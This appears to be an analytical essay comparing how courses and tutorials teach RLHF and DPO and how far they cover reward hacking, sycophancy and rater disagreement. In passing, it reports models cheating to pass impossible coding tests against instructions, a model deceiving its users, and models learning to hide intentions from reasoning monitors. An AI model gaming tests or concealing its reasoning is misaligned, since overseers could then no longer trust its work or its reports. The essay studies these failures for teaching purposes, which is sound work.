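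The Georgia Tech and Boston lectures came before this study, but they could have taught the general danger, because researchers had reported in 2025 that reasoning models sometimes wrote that they intended to cheat while solving coding problems. Park's slide on reward hacking lists padding, sycophancy and over-optimization, which are all faults of learned rewards, and doesn't mention models gaming tests. Mueller and Gao show that DeepSeek's answers got longer during training and comment, "It should make sense!", although they had treated length as suspicious under RLHF. Treating length differently here is defensible, because an automatic check confirms that the longer reasoning reaches more right answers, but the slides don't explain this.

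Hugging Face's recipes also weaken or remove the usual safeguard, the KL penalty. One in the *TRL documentation*, based on DeepSeek's R1-Zero, sets the penalty to 0.001, a hundredth of the 0.1 common in RLHF examples. Another, for a variant of GRPO, sets it to zero. This makes sense if the check can't be fooled, but otherwise little is left to keep the model from exploiting it.

An older starter example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* was, by accident, more instructive than the current one, which rewards correct maths. The older example's "dummy" reward counted the different letters in an answer, so anyone who ran it for long enough could have watched a model get better at a useless task.

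### Which faults count as repaired

The table lists the problems that later methods solve, according to each text. The engineering problems are complexity, instability (including difficult tuning) and cost. The problems with the goal are reward errors, sycophancy, and disagreement or noise among raters.

| Text | Engineering faults solved | Faults in the goal solved |
|---|---|---|
| Park | Complexity, cost | Noise, where an automatic check exists |
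| Mueller and Gao | Complexity, cost | None |
| Weichert | Complexity | None |
| Zhang | Complexity, instability | None |
| Hugging Face, DPO lesson | Complexity, instability, cost | None |
| Hugging Face, library guides | Complexity, instability, cost | Noise and length bias, as optional settings |
| *Basics of DPO* | None | None |
| *Foundations of Large Language Models* | Complexity | Reward errors |

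That makes 14 engineering faults and 4 faults in the goal. The numbers depend on how one divides the faults, but the imbalance is large. Most of these texts therefore present the later methods as repairs, and they are mostly right, since DPO is simpler than PPO and GRPO saves memory. Park's claim about verifiable rewards is also fair for the tasks it covers. No text says that a later method cured sycophancy, but a student who repeatedly hears "simpler, cheaper, more stable" may assume that the later methods also reduced the faults in the goal.

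Park guards against this by ending with three slides of open problems, starting with some that "persist across RLHF variants". Park is blunter about disagreement than any of the Stanford slides, saying that RLHF assumes a single good response that everyone would accept and that "This is wrong." The sycophancy slide slightly overstates the problem when it says that accurate disagreement "gets penalized", because the raters in Sharma and colleagues' data also rewarded truthfulness, though not reliably enough.

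### The four questions

These answers cover written slides, lessons and one transcript, and the lecturers may have said more aloud.

| Text | Reward hacking and over-optimization | Sycophancy | Rater disagreement | Practised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Named, explained, unsolved | Named, explained, unsolved | Named, explained, unsolved | No known exercise |
| Mueller and Gao | Length bias only | Not named | Not named | No known exercise |
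| Weichert | A footnote on "quality degradation" | Not named | Asks who decides what behaviour is acceptable | Students test a model's alignment themselves |
| Hugging Face, 2022 tutorial | Explained through gibberish that fools the reward model | Not named | Named as variance, unsolved | No |
| Hugging Face, DPO lesson and guide | Overfitting and length bias, with settings to adjust | Not named | Noise, with a setting to adjust | Training only |
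| *Basics of DPO* | Overfitting to shortcuts, explained briefly | Not named | Not named | Training only |

Weichert's students saw an example in which a small model politely declined to curse, then listed curse words when asked to explain some. They were then given a link to try the model themselves. This shows them how patchy alignment can be, but not how training on a reward makes it that way.

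In Hugging Face's *Hands-On Exercise*, students train SmolLM3 with DPO and submit it to a leaderboard, so success means a higher score. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and two other models for sycophancy before and after preference training. Students could run the same tests on their own copy to find out whether, besides scoring higher, it had become more willing to abandon a correct answer.

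## How AI safety courses teach RLHF

AI safety courses are about how AI systems go wrong, and most present RLHF as one partial attempt to prevent that. Lecturers in language processing teach the method first and treat its faults as optional material.

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs an eight-week reading programme. The organizers write in the Week 2 outline that participants should learn to judge how RLHF improves alignment "while still leaving important gaps". One of the four core readings is OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, which is also on the reading list for Stanford's CS224N. The other three are about failures: a 2020 DeepMind post on specification gaming (satisfying an objective as written without achieving what was intended), the study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made wrong answers harder to catch, and a report from Apollo Research on a model that deceived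 its users under pressure.

Casper and colleagues' survey of RLHF's problems is only a recommended reading. According to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the organizers assign no work outside the weekly meetings, so many participants probably never open the survey. Neither list includes Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's criticism of the Wen study. Unless a facilitator mentions it, participants will read the study without learning that its result is disputed.

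### Problem first or method first

Scott Niekum's *CS 690S* (2026), a course on AI alignment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, begins with behaviour cloning, which trains a system to copy demonstrations, as instruction tuning does. The next class covers its limitations, the best known of which is that small errors compound. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and can't recover, because nobody demonstrated how. Over 100 steps, it will spend an average of about 37 off course, compared with one if it could recover immediately.

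Reinforcement learning comes next, since it lets a system learn from its own mistakes. The class after that covers reward hacking, so students learn what a flawed reward can do almost four weeks before they reach RLHF. Niekum then spends four classes on learning from human preferences, including one on models of preference and one on performance guarantees, and a fifth class on AI feedback. Before each class, students write a critique of the readings, usually two papers, that must name a weakness in each. These critiques count for 20% of the grade.

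Yu-Xiang Wang spent much less time on RLHF in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)*. The course gave one class to post-training and three to watermarking, hiding a signal in AI-generated text so that software can recognize it later. The slides for the post-training class, *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment* (Wang, 2025), start with the problems. Wang asks whether people agree on human values, and explains GPT-4o's sycophancy by comparing it to the way Instagram and TikTok recommend more of what users have already liked.

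Wang drops these doubts when presenting the methods. Wang asks whether people agree, then writes twelve slides later that they "are good at telling" which of two options is better. The slides on RLHF, DPO and AI feedback list no limitations. Near the end, Wang tells students that best-of-*n* sampling gets close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. That is true of the measured reward, but Gao and colleagues used best-of-*n* sampling to show that answers can get worse as the measured reward rises.

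At Harvard, Boaz Barak covered how developers train language models in the second class of *CS 2881R* (2025), six weeks before the class on scheming, reward hacking and deception. He assigned five papers before the training class: one on InstructGPT, one on Constitutional AI, two from DeepSeek, and one on deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model to reason about written safety rules. In all five, companies describe their own methods. Leo Gao led the 2022 study of over-optimization, but he was scheduled as a guest lecturer for the class on interpretability.

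Justin Chen's notes on the training class, *Modern LLM Training*, explain RLHF clearly but do not mention sycophancy or disagreement among raters. Chen calls instruction tuning and RLHF "the main tools to enforce safety in LLMs". The notes do include one good example of how training can go wrong. If developers punish a model whenever its written reasoning shows bad intentions, the model may learn to hide those intentions instead of behaving better.

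### What the Harvard students did

Harvard's course had the most practical work on misbehaving models. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. The entrance task, described in Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), was to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely.

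For the midterm assignment, students reproduced one of five safety papers and added a small variation. Rinberg thinks universities should do more of this because many papers in the field amount to "we tried a thing and it worked". Students who change the model or the dataset and see the result disappear learn how much a published claim can depend on its set-up.

One group also ran an experiment on cheating for the week on reward hacking. *When Agents Prefer Hacking To Failure* tested four leading models on a simple coding task in 24 scenarios that varied the difficulty, threats and instructions. When the task was impossible, the models often cheated to pass the tests, even if the prompt forbade it, and often admitted it. No Stanford or Pittsburgh course is known to have an exercise this close to reward hacking. But the group tested finished models instead of training one, so they did not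 see how a reward produces cheating. The experiment was optional, so most of the class could only have watched a presentation of about 15 minutes.

### BlueDot's shorter lesson on RLHF

BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in small groups, has reached far more people than any of these universities. It has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, according to the page for its current course, *Technical AI Safety*, though that total covers all its subjects. Other groups reuse its material. TAISI (2025), a student group in Toronto, calls its fellowship curriculum "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's.

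BlueDot used to give RLHF more time. Its older course, *AI Alignment*, spent one of the eight units before the project work on RLHF and AI feedback. The current course covers them in a 70-minute lesson, according to the outline shown with *Unit 1*. BlueDot has since changed the lesson's title from "RLHF and its limits" to "Teaching AI right from wrong", but kept the same three required readings.

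The course as a whole may be more critical than before, even though its new title sounds less so. It spends less time on RLHF, but the approach it teaches no longer depends on RLHF working. BlueDot Impact rebuilt its courses after interviewing more than 50 experts, and organized them around defence in depth, the use of several independent safeguards in case any one fails. In the current outline, a lesson called "Assuming harm" follows the units on training, detecting danger and understanding models.

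BlueDot also reverses MAIA's arrangement by making the criticism required and the Hugging Face tutorial on the method optional. This probably matters a good deal, because Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that it was rare for more than 20 participants to read any one optional resource, although some may have read one without marking it as done.

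The required reading that criticizes RLHF is BlueDot's own article, *Problems with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF) for AI safety*. It names seven problems, including sycophancy, unrepresentative raters and answers too complicated for people to judge, and concludes that more powerful systems will probably need fundamental breakthroughs. The article is weakest on raters. It warns that they may be careless, malicious or unlike the general population, but even a perfectly representative group of careful raters would disagree. One participant's blog post, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2025), offers a deeper criticism. After the group discussed RLHF and Constitutional AI, the participant decided that the method mattered less than where its principles came from, and that this was a much harder problem.

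### A general course with the same material

This material also appears outside safety courses. Chris Maddison taught alignment in CSC2541, a general machine learning course at the University of Toronto, in winter 2025. The slides, *Post-training* (Maddison, 2025), introduce instruction tuning and RLHF and then cover what Maddison calls "wrinkles". One slide reproduces Casper and colleagues' diagram of RLHF's problems, and the next lists several problems they consider fundamental, including that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society.

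Yang could have fitted these two slides into the five minutes that CS224N gave to limitations. They explain little, but they present disagreement as a conflict between people, while Yang calls it noise in the CS224N slides. Maddison closes by telling students to keep asking what the training objective encouraged the model to do.

The table applies the four questions to all six courses. The entries are based on published outlines, slides and notes, so the teachers may have covered more in class.

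| Course | Reward hacking and over-optimization | Sycophancy | Rater disagreement | Practised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | Named, explained, unsolved | Not named | Only in a recommended reading | Discussion only |
| UMass | Has its own class | Not named | Perhaps in the class on models of preference | Written critiques; no known exercise on the weaknesses |
| UC San Diego | Not named | Named, explained by analogy | Raised as a question, then dropped | No known exercise |
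| Harvard | Named, with its definition an open question | Not in the notes on RLHF | Not in the notes on RLHF | One group's experiment on cheating |
| BlueDot | Named, explained, unsolved | Named, explained, unsolved | Only as biased or careless raters | No known exercise |
| Toronto | Named in a diagram | Not named | Named as a fundamental problem | No known exercise |

### The safety courses' own standard stories

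A student who has read MAIA's or BlueDot's material is unlikely to think that RLHF has solved alignment. But these courses also have a canon, and they teach parts of it without the original caveats.

DeepMind's post on specification gaming has been a standard reading for years. It appears in an early outline of the course BlueDot later ran (*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*), in a participant's notes from 2023, and in MAIA's current list. Mu and BlueDot also both use OpenAI's boat race to illustrate the dangers of RLHF, but the boat was trained on the game's score, and no person judged its driving. The example shows that an agent will exploit a bad reward, but not how a reward learned from people goes bad. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a better example, because it learned from human feedback.

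BlueDot's article classes both examples as deception, although the boat deceived nobody and the hand's behavior did not require any awareness of the people watching. The article also says that RLHF is a cause of sycophancy, without the qualifications that Sharma and colleagues attached to their finding. Evidently, teaching materials can drop the qualifications from criticism of a method as well as from praise.

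The most influential part of this canon is the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment means getting it to pursue that objective. If a reward model scores the dangerous answer about leftover rice too highly, outer alignment has failed because the objective is wrong. Inner alignment can fail even when every reward in training is correct. For example, if all the unsafe food in the training questions was meat, the model might learn to warn people about meat and then approve the rice.

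MAIA gives each half of the split its own week. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, made the split a learning objective in a seven-week course for 35 students in Japan. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* uses a similar pair, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* (2024), students practise the split by learning about a failed AI system from a partner, then explaining from memory what type of misalignment it was and why. Kuhn would have called this exercise an exemplar. It gives students practice in classifying failures but doesn't show them training producing one.

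The split between outer and inner alignment fits RLHF awkwardly because the objective is itself a trained model. Suppose raters preferred agreement only when the user was right, but the reward model learned to reward all agreement. This is an outer failure because the language model gets a bad objective. But it also resembles an inner failure, because the reward model learned the wrong rule from good data, just as the language model did with the meat. MAIA's organizers also put one phenomenon in both categories. They recommend a paper on misalignment that emerges from reward hacking as reading for outer alignment, and list the same phenomenon under inner alignment in *Week 3*.

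Some researchers reject the split. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. Turner helped develop shard theory, which describes a trained model as a collection of drives that different situations activate. If that is right, there may be no single goal to compare with the objective. According to Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered*, BlueDot left shard theory out of its October 2024 course but published a short introduction for interested students. Richard Ngo's essay *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* departs less from the split. It assigns these problems to successive phases of training, with "no sharp boundaries" between the phases.

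Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) also arranges the subject differently. Hendrycks calls the exploitation of a flawed measure "proxy gaming" and covers it under robustness, along with inputs designed to fool a model. A later chapter on machine ethics covers conflicts between people's interests.

Ngo, who helped build this canon, warned readers of a follow-on curriculum not to assume that there was a consensus about the usefulness of any research direction, and told them to develop their own views. The split can still help as a checklist, since better feedback may fix a bad objective, while the meat problem needs more varied training questions. Teachers would only have to add that some failures fit both categories.

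### Teaching close to an AI company

Barak works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, which the Harvard syllabus lists as a potential conflict of interest. In Harvard's course evaluation (2025), one student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", even though much of that work is speculative. The student wanted more debate, including with the guest speakers, and thought posting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged it.

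Most of the class seems to have been happier. Of the 35 students who gave an overall rating, 23 chose "excellent", and 27 of 29 said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. Others praised the range of perspectives. But the complaint had some support. Rinberg collected 21 responses to a separate questionnaire and had ChatGPT summarize them. According to the summary, respondents had a fairly strong wish for more time to question speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims.

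A few weeks into the course, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) that he was trying to make sure students did not hear only OpenAI's perspective. He said this was difficult because he could get OpenAI speakers more easily and knew the company's methods best, and he was not yet sure how well he was doing. When a reader suggested inviting more outsiders, he listed seven confirmed speakers from outside OpenAI. According to the syllabus, he would count it as a success if graduates went to work on safety for OpenAI's competitors, governments or non-profits.

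This is a reasonable answer to the worry that he might favour OpenAI, but it only partly answers the student, because someone who doubts the whole approach would want to hear from a speaker who shares that doubt. Four of the seven speakers worked at companies that build such models, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The other three came from METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study the risks of those models.

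One reader of Rinberg's account also worried that courses close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger of self-improving AI systems, which OpenAI has said it wants to develop. Barak did give that subject a full class, with readings for and against an intelligence explosion. Another reader thought it was acceptable for a teacher to work for an AI company if they told students how controversial that choice is. This reader was more concerned that people with stronger worries about AI rarely get to teach at universities.

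Other courses have ties to industry. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave Wang's students at UC San Diego free access to its training service. According to the course page, sponsorship does not influence content or grading. Experts from Cambridge and OpenAI developed BlueDot's older alignment curriculum, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*.

It is hard to show that any of these ties changed what students learned about RLHF. Barak works at OpenAI, and his required readings for the training class include no paper mainly about the method's faults, but the reading list for Stanford's CS224N doesn't include one either. BlueDot, whose curriculum OpenAI staff helped develop, now requires an article devoted to those faults.

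## What the teaching texts leave out, and why

Most safety courses treat RLHF with suspicion and most language-processing courses treat it as a tool, but both cover its weaknesses incompletely. The table compares 18 courses, books and tutorials. Each cell lists which of four things the text does with a weakness: names it, explains its mechanism, gives students practice with it, or presents it as unsolved. "Partly" means the text covers only one form of the weakness or describes it as something else. A dash means the written material doesn't cover it.

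| Text | Reward hacking and over-optimization | Sycophancy | Rater disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, CS224N, 2026 | Named, partly explained, partly unsolved | – | Partly named and explained, as noise and bias |
| Sharma, CS224R, 2026 | Named, partly explained, partly unsolved | Named, partly unsolved | Partly named, as noise |
| Yoder, Pittsburgh | Named | – | Partly named, as unreliability |
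| Jurafsky and Martin, preference sections, 2025 | – | – | – |
| Jurafsky and Martin, introduction, 2026 | Partly explained, for evaluation only | Named, practised, unsolved | Partly named, as conflicting values; unsolved |
| Lambert, book and lectures | Named, explained, unsolved | Named, explained, partly unsolved | Named, partly explained, unsolved |
| Park, Georgia Tech | Named, explained, unsolved | Named, explained, unsolved | Named, explained, unsolved |
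| Mueller and Gao, Boston | Partly named, as length bias | – | – |
| Weichert, University of Washington | Partly named, in a footnote | – | Partly named, as a question about who decides |
| Hugging Face, 2022 tutorial | Partly named, explained | – | Named, as variance; unsolved |
| Hugging Face, DPO lesson and guide | Partly named, as overfitting and length bias | – | Partly named, as noise |
| *Basics of DPO* | Partly named and explained, as overfitting | – | – |
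| MAIA | Named, explained, unsolved | – | – |
| UMass | Named, in a class of its own | – | Unclear |
| UC San Diego | – | Named, partly explained | Partly named, as a question |
| Harvard | Named, practised by one group, partly unsolved | – | – |
| BlueDot | Named, explained, unsolved | Named, explained, unsolved | Partly named, as carelessness and bias |
| Maddison, Toronto | Named | – | Named, unsolved |

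All 18 teaching texts are in English, and nine of the ten university courses are American. The courses are also ones whose teachers put material online, so they may not be typical. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. Its 24 American syllabi came mostly from public repositories because universities restrict access to many others.

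Slides also omit what lecturers say aloud. Mu's recorded 2023 lecture was clearer about disagreement than its slides, and Liu's notes on Sharma's lecture explain sycophancy, which the slides only name. So students may have heard about a weakness even where the table has a dash. The table's rows also aren't independent, because Yang, Sharma and Yoder all adapted Mu's deck.

### Which problems get named

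The texts name reward hacking or over-optimization most often. Ten of the 18 do so outright, and six more cover part of it. They leave out sycophancy most often, and 12 don't cover it at all. Twelve texts raise rater disagreement in some form, but only four name it outright. Six of those twelve describe it as noise, variance, unreliability or carelessness, which all suggest that better data collection would remove it.

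The table only partly supports the impression that teachers usually name a problem but rarely give students practice with it or admit that it is unsolved. The texts commonly name reward hacking, but not the other two weaknesses. Across all three, a text names the problem outright in 20 of 54 possible cases. In 11 of those 20, it also presents the problem as clearly unsolved, so that admission isn't rare once a text has named the problem. But Lambert, Park, MAIA and BlueDot account for eight of those 11 admissions. The remaining texts name a problem in 11 cases and present it as clearly unsolved in three of them.

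Practice with RLHF's limitations is rare. The only exercise for all students is Jurafsky and Martin's on sycophancy, and one group at Harvard ran an experiment on cheating. The lack of exercises doesn't always reflect a decision about limitations, since the copy of Jurafsky and Martin's post-training chapter that a 2026 course assigned ends without exercises on any topic, including DPO.

### What could explain the gaps

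Lack of class time forces lecturers to cut something, but it doesn't determine what they cut. Yang planned only five minutes for limitations. Defining sycophancy takes about ten seconds, but Yang's slides instead include a derivation of the policy gradient, the basic rule for turning scores into changes to the model. If time were the main reason for the omissions, longer treatments would cover more. Lambert's book does, but Park covered all three weaknesses in the slides for a single class, while Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft covers none of them in a whole chapter.

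Deliberate simplification for beginners seems to explain only some of the omissions. It may explain why Yang's CS224N doesn't ask whose values the feedback represents, while the narrower CS329X does. But Jurafsky and Martin put sycophancy in their first chapter, which they wrote for newcomers, and Yang listed it as a topic in a one-session introduction to generative AI. The idea that people want different things is also much easier to grasp than the Bradley–Terry formula, so texts that leave it out probably don't do so because it is too difficult.

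Fewer texts in the table name rater disagreement outright than any other problem. Publication lag doesn't easily explain this, because OpenAI and Anthropic had measured the disagreement by the spring of 2022. Lag better explains the omission of sycophancy. Jurafsky and Martin, Sharma, and Lambert all gave it more attention in later versions, and Lambert's changelog shows that he finished his first complete draft in April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update. But lag doesn't explain why Yang, Yoder, Weichert, and Mueller and Gao all taught RLHF in 2026 without naming sycophancy in their slides.

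Courses that copy from each other are likely to share gaps, and sometimes wording. Sharma and Yang use the same slide on noisy judgments, word for word. Textbooks can have the same effect. Slides from UNC Charlotte use the headings "LLM Preference Data", "Modeling Preferences" and "Learning to Score Preferences", which closely match three consecutive section titles in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter. A lecturer who followed that chapter to the end would find a heading on limitations with no text under it.

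Teachers can copy criticism too. Maddison reproduced Casper and colleagues' diagram of RLHF's problems. *Alignment*, a lecture in the language-processing course CSCI 5541, includes slides from five other people and a part on "Challenges in Alignment". Copying better explains why a gap persists than why the original author left it.

Teachers may also prefer material they can derive on a slide or mark in an assignment, which would explain why the methods get equations and exercises while the problems get a few sentences. This fits Jurafsky and Martin's order of writing and the near-absence of practice. It also fits the RLHF Book's plan for Lambert's lectures, which requires derivations that "never skip a line" for the KL penalty but lists a slide with Gao and colleagues' formulas as an optional extra. The difference makes sense because a lecturer can derive DPO from its assumptions, whereas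 Gao and colleagues chose their curves to fit the data, so the lecturer can only show that they fit.

The same reason doesn't apply to rater disagreement. Yang and Sharma both show the formula for the ideal policy on the way to DPO, and students could use it to work out what happens to a minority. If a share *p* of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the reward model learns a gap of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Putting that gap into the formula shows that the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by

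$$
\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}
$$

With β at 0.1, even a 55–45 split in favor of answer A multiplies the model's odds of choosing A over B by about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it chooses A 88% of the time afterward. This question takes a few lines of algebra and has one right answer, so it would be easy to mark. Lambert says in his eighth lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that preferences are "what we reach for when there is no right answer". That makes an essay on whose preferences should count hard to grade, but students can still calculate what the training does with them.

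Employers' needs would favour teaching about faults that spoil a training run, which matches the order in the table fairly well. A model that exploits its reward can end up producing obvious nonsense, such as the answer in Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that just repeats "Javascript". An engineer would notice that, but sycophancy can look like success, as it did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. Disagreement among raters is even harder to notice, because the reward model's score doesn't show it.

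However, there is no direct evidence that employers influenced any of these texts. Lambert wants his readers to get jobs, yet he covers all three weaknesses. After the GPT-4o episode, companies also have good reason to want engineers who can recognize sycophancy.

The table suggests that authors aren't leaving out problems to protect methods they built careers on, because the people closest to RLHF don't admit the least. Lambert tells his students that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". Sharma, who helped invent DPO, names sycophancy and says DPO has "similar properties to RLHF", a more modest claim than Mueller and Gao make for it. Weichert and Yoder, who have no known stake in either method, cover less.

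People who work on a method also know its faults best, which could offset any reluctance to discuss them. Their ties may still affect what they blame for those faults. Manning's edition of Lambert's book introduces its third part by calling RLHF "fundamentally a data problem", which draws readers' attention to the preferences a company collected rather than the method that turns them into one score.

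These explanations overlap too much for 18 texts to separate them. Still, the choice of which problems to keep fits best with teachers preferring material they can derive, mark or use to fix a failing training run. Copying helps explain why old wording survives, and ties to the method fit the evidence worst.

### Postponing a problem and leaving it out

The strongest defence of leaving problems out of a first course is that students need to understand a method before they can understand its faults. Someone who doesn't know what a reward model is can memorize "RLHF leads to reward hacking" but can't use it. Kuhn defended narrow training on similar grounds, and the psychology students who misread *p*-values just after reading a warning show that a warning can achieve little. Students who know the method well may also find its faults themselves, as one of Mu's students did with over-optimization.

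Teachers often postpone difficult material, and doing so isn't dishonest. Yang referred CS224N students to CS234 for reinforcement learning and linked to that course's slides for the details of PPO, so a student who wanted to know more could easily find it.

But leaving a problem out of a lesson postpones it only if students will meet it later. Yang's slides name a later course for reinforcement learning but not for the limitations of RLHF, and they don't mention Yang's own CS329X, which covers some of those limitations. Later classes in CS224N may have returned to the subject. Someone who takes *Basics of DPO* to learn a skill for work may never take another course, and so never be taught what it left out, even if the teacher thought of the lesson as a beginning.

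A separate course on ethics or society might fill the gap. In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) examined whether such courses connect harms to how the technology works. They started with three courses at their own university, used a registry of 335 courses to find others, and confirmed 16 as relevant. So far they have analysed six in depth, using syllabi, learning objectives and assignments.

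All six courses covered harms such as bias, surveillance and misinformation. Some, including a course on computational ethics for language processing, traced harms to particular choices about data, models or evaluation. Others, such as a course on the design of social technology, criticized whole platforms without always making that connection. Courses with more technical depth tended to explain harms more clearly but paid less attention to communication and governance. Courses built around cases or projects best linked technology to harm.

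Zare and colleagues call these findings early, and the way they chose courses limits the findings further. They included only courses that dealt with societal impacts, so all six were certain to cover harms. They also excluded purely technical courses, so the study can't show how often those leave out harms. But it does show that a student could take a course on AI's effects on society and still not learn how raters' preferences lead a model to flatter people.

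The other place to learn about limitations is in research itself, usually from a supervisor. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) studied how well this works while developing REAL ML, a set of guided activities to help machine learning researchers find and describe the limitations of their own work. They interviewed 20 such researchers about a paper each had written, then six experts from areas such as psychology and research ethics who also knew machine learning. Four more researchers tried a near-final version of the activities on their own and answered a survey.

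Junior researchers reported much more difficulty recognizing limitations than senior ones. Several participants said the skill can take years to learn, because few published papers discuss limitations and beginners have to rely on their advisors. Advisors had told two participants that they listed too many limitations. Over half of the participants feared that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected, and one said that mentioning too few could also get it rejected. Even with more than five years in the field, two researchers who said they had no trouble recognizing limitations defined them only in narrow terms such as "lack of generalizability".

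Smith and colleagues recruited their interviewees through social media and acknowledge that the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also asked about the limitations of researchers' own papers, not about teaching the limitations of a well-known method. Even so, the interviews weaken the assumption that students will learn about the problems later. That could take several years and depend on a single supervisor, who may have learned to keep the list of limitations short. Some of those students go on to write course slides, so lack of training may be another reason for the gaps in the table.

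Smith and colleagues also tried two ways of starting the activities. When they began with a list of common types of limitation, participants focused too much on the examples. Asking first about the decisions the researchers had made and the constraints they had faced worked better. A lecturer with five minutes could do something similar by asking students three questions before telling them about the boat that went round in circles: who rated the answers, what could the raters check, and what happens to the raters who were outvoted?

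## How teaching shapes what new researchers work on

A lecturer might present alignment to a student as the training stage that follows instruction tuning. The homework is to train a model with DPO, and the mark depends on how often the model beats a baseline. For the final project, the student changes one term in the DPO loss, raises the win rate by two points and gets a first publication. When somebody later asks whether it was fair to the 40 raters who lost every 60–40 vote, the student answers that this is a question for ethicists.

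Gaps in courses would become gaps in research if many students learned a narrow definition, practised optimization, chose a project of the same kind, and came to see the remaining questions as another field's business. Even if 70% of students took each of these steps after taking the one before, only about 24% would take all four. There is good evidence that students learn the narrow definition and much less for the other steps, and none of it separates the effect of teaching from other influences on young researchers.

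### What "alignment" has come to mean

Researchers use the word "alignment" in both a wide and a narrow sense. The systematic review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) uses the wide sense. It covers 172 papers, 85 of them in depth, and describes a field made up largely of methods and proposals for how to think about the problem.

Technical papers often use "alignment" in the narrow sense. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO could "democratize alignment research" by making preference learning efficient, a claim that makes sense only if alignment research is mostly preference learning. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the many variants of DPO as answers to "specific alignment challenges". Its examples include excessive KL divergence, wordy answers and the need for a fixed reference model, most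 of which are faults in a training run.

Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In his list, the word "align" appears only under preference fine-tuning, which he describes as largely a matter of style. He defines post-training as a whole as making models "more useful for downstream tasks", with no mention of safety. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis and spends the season improving everything around it. One of his examples is a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48, mostly through better post-training. Lambert qualifies this account in later chapters, but a student who stopped at the introduction could conclude that alignment is about style and that post-training succeeds when benchmark scores rise.

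The narrow usage is therefore well documented, but courses may not have created it. Both surveys date from March 2025, and lecturers read papers like these before writing slides. The documents also can't show whether students who learn the narrow meaning forget the wide one.

### What earns marks

*CS 594* (2025), a course titled "RLHF Theory for AI-Alignment and Fine-Tuning LLMs", covers less alignment than its title suggests. The course description lists reward misspecification, Goodhart's law, and outer and inner alignment, but only the first of the 19 scheduled lectures introduces alignment. The other 18 are about the theory of learning from rewards, preferences and demonstrations.

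Three of those lectures cover duelling bandits, a mathematical model of learning from comparisons. An algorithm repeatedly shows a person two options and learns only which one the person prefers. The usual target is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a majority of comparisons. If A is the winner and the algorithm shows options *i* and *j*, a standard measure of its error in that round, called regret, is

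$$
\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P(A \succ i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \big(P(A \succ j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]
$$

where *P*(A ≻ *i*) is the probability that a person prefers A to *i*, and equals ½ when *i* is A itself. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60 to 40. Showing B twice costs 0.1, and showing A twice costs nothing. An algorithm that settles on A for everyone gets a perfect score, although 40 of every 100 people want B. A student could solve every problem of this kind without having to think about those 40 people. If preferences run in a circle, as in Lambert's example of three raters and three answers, there is no Condorcet winner at all.

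Students in the same course also earn 15% of the grade, more than the quiz is worth, by posting a new unresolved problem every week and explaining why it matters. This is the best counterexample to the idea that technical courses reward only better optimization. However, the problem has to come from that week's lectures, so most weeks it will probably concern the mathematics of bandits or reinforcement learning.

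Safety courses face some of the same pressure. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, Roy Rinberg writes that a good assignment is "hard to do and easy to verify", so students had to recreate a main figure from a published paper. But for open-ended final projects, he and his colleagues also gave credit for explaining why the work would matter.

Course documents are decent evidence of what teachers reward, but they don't show whether marks change what students find interesting. Students who dislike an exercise, for example, may choose their project to get away from it.

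### What students and fellows went on to do

Harvard's final projects are the closest thing here to direct evidence of what students choose to work on. About 70 students produced roughly 23 projects, only about five of which came from a long list of ideas Rinberg had collected from other researchers. He noticed that students preferred "flashy" topics from the lectures, especially persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Other groups tried to identify an unknown model from its answers, or investigated "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to reinforce users' delusions.

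So lectures may influence students more than a list of suggestions does. This supports the claim that students choose projects similar to what they were taught, although in this case they were taught how models go wrong. If the effect is real, lecturers could use it to draw students towards RLHF's unsolved problems.

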